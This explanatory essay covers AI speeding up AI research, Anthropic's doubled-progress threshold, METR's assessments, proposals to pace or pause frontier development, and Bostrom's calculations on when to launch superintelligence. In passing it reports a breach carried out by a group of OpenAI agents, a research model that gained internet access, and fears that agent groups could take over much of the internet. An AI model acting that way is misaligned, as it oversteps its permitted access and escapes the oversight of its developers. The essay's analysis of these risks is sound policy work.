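Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubled progress therefore means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because twice the input doesn't always yield twice the progress.

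The baseline is past progress without a significant contribution from AI. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Because this baseline is fixed, gradual increases add up toward the doubling. If the pace rose by 50% every year, it would never double in a single year, but after two years it would be 2.25 times the original.

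AI now writes much of developers' code, so nobody can observe how fast they would progress without it. This counterfactual becomes harder to check with each generation of AI.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats, and fund ambitious security research. It might also delay the model, depending on how far its rivals have progressed.

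### Has progress doubled?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

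The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter given how uncertain the estimates are. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes large.

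METR also investigated the pace directly, sending a small team to work with Anthropic for 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column of the table applies each estimate to Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly progress.

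| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the baseline | What ninefold progress would become |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | 81-fold (17 to 729) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times | 22-fold |

Because progress compounds, modest uncertainty about its pace leads to very large uncertainty about the result. METR's range includes a mild acceleration that would leave Anthropic well below its threshold and a stronger one that would put it far above.

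METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, this estimate implies that it would have been about 1.2 times the baseline if AI hadn't helped. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about speed, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge.

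Evidence from outside the company also points to an acceleration. In data from 2023 onward, the research group Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, improved about two to three times as fast as other models. This part of the acceleration seems to have come from a new kind of model, which isn't the same as AI taking over research.

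Sceptics doubt that the acceleration is alarming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and that progress might or might not speed up. He is right to be wary of measuring progress by the amount of code, since METR estimated that progress had increased much less than the amount of code had. But this criticism doesn't refute METR's assessment, which was published five months later and based mainly on what the models could do.

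METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in its May review of the company's February risk report. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked a large acceleration before full automation, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". When a measurement can't show whether a company has crossed its own threshold, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Anthropic were as cautious about the pace of progress as it was about Claude Opus 4, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

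### From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did. Later that year, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a conditional pause. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place.

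Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But his argument is mainly about alignment research. Governments and software companies could have used six months to prepare for later models even if safety researchers had little to study.

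In 2026 the call for a slowdown came from inside the industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June for a mechanism that could pause AI development around the world. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

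Amodei's essay followed in September. He was worried by how much faster AI had been advancing since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the Hugging Face breach, which a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

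Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting technical progress. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
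3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and METR has since become one of its evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law with a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

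Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company has also delayed the full internal use of one model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

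Each of OpenAI's pauses was a response to an incident. Altman said the incident Amodei cited had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Such a pause gives a company time to fix a known fault, but it starts only after something has gone wrong.

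### How much time would the waiting periods buy?

Waiting after every model can reduce the backlog of undefended dangerous capabilities because it lengthens every gap between new ones, while a single delay postpones the next one but leaves later gaps unchanged. If a new capability arrived every 3 months and took 12 months to defend against, a 90-day wait after every model could at most double the gap and cut the number undefended from four to two. A 14-day wait could cut it only to about three and a half.

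The real effect would be smaller because research would continue with older models during the wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If developers waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement from January 2027, the median delay would be about 2 months for fully automating AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automating nearly all white-collar work. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are highly uncertain, and they depend on the group's expectation that AI will soon take over AI research.

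By the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later training run uses those improvements.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls the same six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland use different baselines. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which makes it a large commercial sacrifice, while Lifland considers how far it postpones the date when AI becomes dangerous, which is very little. The delay may still have been worth more than two or three days of safety, since Anthropic used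 it to fix security problems that would otherwise have remained.

The mathematician Olle Häggström judges the 14-day wait against a complete stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and to less in practice because research would continue.

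The analogy assumes that the driver learns nothing on the way. If a slower pace let researchers see where the danger lay, slowing down could be enough. But Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superhuman AI safe, so getting the risk very low would require many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and, if China refused, resume as slowly as competition allowed.

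They also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this too, but prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Judging whether a model is safe enough involves contested decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, while an inspector could measure computing power more objectively. However, a cap would slow safe projects as well as unsafe ones, and developers could gradually do more within it as their methods improved.

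### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast progress in the laboratory doesn't produce equally fast change in the world. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from people and organisations adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity, partly because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. If AI follows the same pattern, society will have years to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use that time to make institutions more resilient than to restrict the technology.

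The argument that slow adoption limits the risks of AI is convincing for harms that depend on wide use. AI can't cause an accident in a power station that hasn't installed it, and a cautious operator can wait for years of evidence before installing it. Doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic may therefore have little effect on the risk of such accidents for some time.

Slow adoption is a less convincing safeguard against deliberate attacks. A criminal doesn't need to reorganise an industry before using a new model. The slow adopters may be the defenders, such as a hospital that takes months to install an update. Defence then takes longer, and the backlog of defensive work grows. AI companies also adopt their own products exceptionally fast. Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. AI self-improvement takes place inside these companies,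 so slow adoption elsewhere does little to restrain it.

### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave several reasons to expect this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). One is the danger of sudden catch-up. If a government banned large training runs for two years, companies could keep buying better chips and improving their methods, then use all of these gains at once when the ban ended. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly progress, the first model after the pause could be an 81-fold advance in a single step. Without the pause, there would have been two ninefold steps, with time to study the model in between.

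That is an upper limit, since some improvements depend on training large models and wouldn't happen during a ban. A government could also reduce the problem by raising the permitted amount of computing power gradually, or by limiting chips and research as well as training. Pacing largely avoids the problem because development never stops. At a rate of ninefold progress a year, six weeks brings an advance of only about 30%. But after a poorly designed pause, defenders could face several dangerous capabilities in the same month, following two quiet years.

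Belrose also argued that a pause would make safety research worse. Researchers learn by testing their ideas on the most advanced models, and she pointed out that earlier work done without such models had produced little of practical use. During a pause, researchers might perfect methods that fail on the next generation of models.

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 for a similar reason, but he thinks current models are capable enough to make extra time useful. A pause on training new models would also leave researchers free to study existing ones. How much this helps depends on whether today's models share the faults of the more dangerous models to come. If a fault appears only in more capable models, studying weaker ones will not reveal it, however long researchers spend. This is a reason to advance in small steps with long gaps between them, and to doubt that an indefinite pause could ever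 produce proof that it was safe to resume.

Any slowdown also postpones AI's benefits, including the medical advances Amodei hopes for, and leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer. It has financial costs too. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. These drawbacks grow with the delay, so they count much more heavily against Lifland's years of slower progress than against a 90-day wait.

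### Would less careful developers take the lead?

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace, and this argument applies to countries as well as companies. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

How serious this is depends on the size of the lead. In July, Mowshowitz put the best Chinese open model four to six months behind the leading closed ones. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is a third to a half of that lead. American companies could wait that long and stay ahead if they all did so, though they would have less time to deal with anything unexpected. They couldn't slow down for several years without an agreement with China. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree more about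 how much time safety requires than about the danger from rivals.

Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) accepts that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but criticises Anthropic for adding to the race. Amodei says Anthropic leads by example, since competitors copy its safety practices when job candidates cite them as a reason for choosing the company. But competitors also respond to its more capable models by building their own. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks it has less influence.

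Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do. If that were accurate, a company would keep racing even when certain that its rivals had slowed down, and only penalties could stop it. The July statement suggests a more hopeful situation, in which many people in these companies would prefer to slow down if their rivals did the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The main obstacle in such a game is a lack of trust, and companies can build some trust by letting outsiders verify what they are doing.

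Embedded evaluators are useful even if they don't slow anyone down at first, because OpenAI and Google would have little reason to observe a waiting period if they couldn't tell whether Anthropic was secretly using its newest model for research. Verification between countries is harder. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei, but a hotline doesn't let either government check how fast the other's laboratories are moving.

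## Does delaying AI carry risks that belong in the baseline?

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that better medicine might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during any delay in developing AI. If advanced AI could prevent some of these deaths and disasters, a baseline that ignores them makes delay look safer than it is. People who want to slow AI down often use such a baseline when they compare AI's dangers with a world that carries on as it is.

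The argument mainly concerns superintelligence, which Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". It has less bearing on whether a company should release a slightly better model in March or in June, because delaying a small improvement by a few months gives up little protection.

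### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk (Ord's term in *The Precipice*; Bostrom called it a step risk) comes once, when the world passes from one condition to another. Launching the first superintelligent system would be a transition risk if almost all the danger lay in whether that system turned out to be safe.

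Delay adds to the state risk, but it can reduce the transition risk if researchers use the time well. Suppose that launching a superintelligent system now carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation, and that ten more years of research would cut this to 5%. Other dangers could cause an equally severe catastrophe in the meantime. The total risk of waiting is then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly background risk)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.05)

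| Background risk a year | Chance of getting through ten years | Total risk of waiting | Risk of launching now | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.0% | 6.9% | 10% | Wait |
| 0.54% | 94.7% | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| 1% | 90.4% | 14.1% | 10% | Launch now |

In this example, waiting is safer only if the background risk is below about 0.54% a year. Ord's estimates for the century, excluding AI, average about 0.08% a year, which would make waiting much safer.

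The table's figures also hold only if a successful launch ends the background risk. If AI left a 1% yearly risk unchanged, the total risk over the ten years would be 18.6% for launching now and 14.1% for waiting. At that rate, launching now is safer only if AI removes more than about 54% of the background risk. A superintelligent system might well stop a natural pandemic, but ending the risk of nuclear war would also require governments to accept its help or lose the power to refuse it.

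### Is launching superintelligence like surgery?

The background risk is much higher for an individual than for humanity, because people die of old age and disease even if civilisation survives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what this implies for people alive today. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because people who decline it would still die of other causes.

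His simplest calculation allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy of 73 and its median age of just over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. The average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

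(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The limit is so high because the lifespan superintelligence is assumed to provide is 35 times as long as the life at risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the 97% in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only the level of risk up to which launching raises life expectancy, under the stated assumptions. Many readers took it as the risk he thinks humanity should accept, which he denied. The calculation leaves out how people share the gains and losses, and whether the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the fortieth. The paper adds that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

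### How long is it worth waiting for a safer launch?

Bostrom then allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

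The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. Finding the t that makes E(t) largest gives a rule for when to stop waiting. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, p* is 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, and another year of ordinary deaths would cost about as much. The rule therefore favours launching with a risk of nearly one in five that everyone dies. These are some of Bostrom's results for the best delay:

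| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast safety progress favours a short delay because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because people would die during the wait while safety barely improved. A high starting risk combined with fairly slow progress favours the longest delays.

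The calculations so far count a year of life the same whenever it comes. Economists often apply a discount rate, which gives less weight to benefits further in the future. At a modest rate of 3% a year, an expected 40 years are worth about 18 years today and an expected 1,400 years about 33. Because the longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, the highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never falls from 97%, the best-known number in the debate, to 44%.

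Bostrom also considers how good the extra years would be. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the 44% would rise to 72%. On the other hand, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. With all three adjustments, and a typical health economics estimate of this loss, the best delay would be 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The risk at launch would still be about 21%.

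### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

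In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20%, and 6.3 years for 80%. In the 20% case, the risk has fallen to about 10% by the end of the pause. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The calculation therefore supports a brief pause only to the extent that the assumed burst of progress is realistic, and nobody has yet had such a system to study.

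The same assumption favours hurrying towards that point. If the system would normally be ten years away and the starting risk is 20%, people alive today would do best if developers could build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei, by contrast, wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability. Waiting until the last stage to pause requires developers to recognise that stage and be able to stop there.

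Bostrom also replaces the fixed pause with a series of safety tests. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. In a scenario with the system five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit is limited partly because the imagined tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. There is no benefit if a developer launches regardless of the test results.

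### When does faster growth lower the total risk?

Economists have studied the related question of whether faster technological growth leaves humanity safer in the end. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave one answer in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarises the argument, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could raise the risk for a while but still improve the chance of long-run survival by ending this period sooner.

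The spending part rests on earlier work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, but another year of life remains valuable. They therefore spend a growing share of their income on health and safety.

A stripped-down version shows what the speed part needs. Let A stand for the level of technology and δ(A) for the yearly risk at that level. The risk that accumulates during the dangerous period is:

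accumulated risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress) dA

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so roughly halves the accumulated risk if the yearly risk stays the same. If the dangerous period would last 100 years, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18%. At double the speed, the period lasts 50 years and the total falls to 9.5%. If the faster pace raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would still be only 14%, but at 0.4% it would return to about 18%.

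This reasoning works for state risks. If the danger lies in the step itself, such as a 10% chance that the first superintelligent system is unsafe, taking the step sooner doesn't reduce the danger, and increases it if researchers have less time to prepare. Growth also protects people only if they spend their new wealth on safety, and competition pushes AI companies to spend theirs on the next model. The theory gives a good reason to use vaccines or better disease surveillance to get through a dangerous period faster, but a weaker reason to hurry with AI, which may itself be the largest source of danger.

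### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who can run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and who must choose when to stop. AI is a state risk in this model, because the danger lasts as long as the planner keeps running it.

A simple version of the problem can be written in one line. Let g be the growth rate with AI, δ the yearly risk of extinction, T the number of years the planner runs it, c₀ consumption at the start and u the value people get from a level of consumption. The planner chooses T to make this as large as possible:

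e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is how well off the survivors are. Running AI for another year is worth it as long as:

g > δ × v

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If v is 5, people would give up five years' worth of consumption for one more year of life. As they get richer, extra consumption means less to them and v rises, so at some point the planner stops.

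The answer depends heavily on how quickly v rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that growth is 10%, the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and v starts at 5. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the planner runs AI for 50 years and accepts a 39% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about 6 years, having accepted a risk of about 6%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts in either case. Two people could agree on the growth rate and the danger and still reach very different conclusions because one of them cares much more about becoming very rich.

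If AI halved the death rate, people would live twice as long on average, so even a 50% risk of immediate death would not lower their life expectancy. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the total risk worth accepting is much greater if AI can reduce mortality. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on curing disease and ageing than on making people rich.

### What about future people?

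Bostrom's results in the 2026 paper count only people who are already alive. Extinction, unlike ordinary deaths during a delay, would also prevent every later generation from existing. He leaves this for later work, though in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay can be best for humanity as a whole if it lowers the risk of extinction.

The background rate, and therefore the best delay, depends on whom we count. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. For people alive today, the background rate is their 2.5% yearly chance of dying, and the best delay is eight months. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, it is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If this is 0.1%, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9%.

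Most people probably care about both their own lives and future generations. One reader on LessWrong recalculated Bostrom's delays for people who would give up a tenth of their expected remaining years to help future generations exist. In the same case, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would drop from 18.6% to about 6%, but about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch.

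In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a deniability clause. If critics complain that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing that analysis first and postponing the one about humanity's survival, which may come too late.

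Bostrom addressed much the same complaint from other critics in his replies on LessWrong under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people count, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

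That is a fair description of most public spending, but it doesn't justify giving future people no weight. As one of the critics replied, caring less about future generations is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. In the recalculation, even moderate concern for them makes a large difference.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, a seriously ill person who can expect to live five more years does best if the launch comes as soon as the risk is below 65%. For a young person with 60 years left, the threshold is 13%.

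Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. His argument depends on whether they would receive the treatments. Suppose that only a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, even though any risk at all would shorten the expected lives of nine people in ten.

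Another reader gave a starker example, in which a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so launching passes Bostrom's simplest test. Bostrom replied that people may have reason to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from allowing technology to advance, and that many care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points seem right, but the simple calculation includes neither, which is also a reason not to rely on it.

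### Would AI deliver long lives?

The calculations assume that a successful launch would lower the death rate at once. Bostrom notes that new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people, though he says this about AI systems weaker than superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of being able to greatly extend life, the 97% limit would only fall to 77%, so doubt about long life weakens the argument less than discounting does. Combining the same doubt with a 3% discount rate cuts the limit to about 7%.

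If better medicine lowered the death rate before the launch of superintelligence, people could wait longer for a safer system. In the scenario with the burst of safety progress, this would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a starting risk of 80%. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such medicine is over the next few decades. He replied that faster progress in longevity medicine would favour a longer wait, but that progress so far has been slow. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. His simplest comparison leaves out the option of using such limited AI for medicine while holding off on building superintelligence.

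The calculations also treat death as the worst outcome. One reader pointed out that a small group might control a superintelligent system and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The limits in Bostrom's paper are too high for people who would rather die than live that way.

### Does everyone have to consent?

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he takes as a sign of elitism. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but nobody has asked most of the people whom a failed AI launch would kill. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would be excessive because it would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

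He also doubts that people want what the calculations assume. He thinks the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but it exposes a gap in Bostrom's argument. A longer expected life is good for people only to the extent that they value it, and many also want their children to have a future, or the world to stay recognisable. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, because older people would wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would hurry for their grandparents'.

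When a reader raised a similar objection about the patient's right to choose, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who ought to make it. He also expects that the people who decide in practice won't use the most legitimate process. His reply is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's complaint that a company might act on the result without asking anyone.

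Delay raises a consent problem too, because people who die while waiting for a cure didn't agree to the wait. Two LessWrong readers argued over whether the problem is as serious for delay as it is for development. One said that a person with cancer who dies because a government held up the cure has been harmed. The other said that the disease killed the patient, and that the government had only failed to provide a benefit. Both would count the death when estimating what people lose through a delay. They disagree about whether preventing it could justify exposing billions of other people to a new danger, and life expectancy figures can't resolve that disagreement.

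## How much risk do other dangerous industries accept?

A company that builds a dangerous technology can't ask everyone on Earth for consent, so somebody has to decide how much risk it may impose. In older industries, regulators do this, usually by starting from risks that people already run. Koessler and colleagues describe three methods in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some regulators look at the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving, and a few systematically weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy a limit from another industry or country.

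### Turning an existing risk into a limit

The figures below are yearly chances of death for one person, except in the last row.

| Rule | Highest risk allowed | Existing risk behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear goal, sudden death | 1 in 2 million | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| US nuclear goal, cancer | 1 in 500,000 | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes |
| European rail, GAMAB | No fixed number | The risk of a comparable existing system |
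| European rail, MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 5% of the lowest natural death rate |
| Britain, workers | 1 in 1,000 | The most dangerous ordinary jobs |
| Britain, public near a large plant | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| Britain, public near a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | A public inquiry's proposal |
| Aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure | The accident record of earlier aircraft |

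The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor long required that reactors pose "no undue risk", without saying how much risk was undue. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, two official inquiries into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island told the commission to spell out its objectives. In 1986 it adopted this rule:

added yearly risk ≤ 0.1% × existing yearly risk of the same kind of death

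Accidents of all kinds killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year and cancer about 1 in 500, which gives the figures in the table. The first limit applies to the average person living within a mile of the plant, and the second to the population within ten miles. The commission thought 0.1% was low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry.

The NRC also has a goal for society as a whole, which is that nuclear power should be about as safe as other practical ways of generating electricity, or safer. In 1980 its advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant causes 10 to 200 deaths for every ten billion kilowatt hours, roughly a year's output from one large reactor. The committee proposed a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and an upper limit of ten.

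GAMAB, one of the two rail rules described in the European railway standard EN 50126, takes its name from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than a comparable existing one, so an engineer may accept more of one kind of accident in exchange for less of another. Each new system can become the baseline for the next, which keeps the permitted risk level or lowers it. A moving baseline for AI raises the permitted risk when it lets every new model be slightly riskier than the last.

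Under the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) rule, a new technical system may add a yearly risk of death equal to at most 5% of the natural rate in the age group where that rate is lowest. In developed countries, this group is children of about 5 to 15, whose yearly chance of death is around 2 in 10,000. The limit is 5% because a person encounters up to about 20 technical systems, so their combined risk would at most match the natural rate.

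Britain's limits come from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. Offshore oil workers, coalface miners and roofers ran a yearly risk of death of around 1 in 1,000, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers ran more. HSE made that the limit for workers and set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. An inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point called for 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that figure for new nuclear stations, based on what they could achieve as well as what the public would tolerate.

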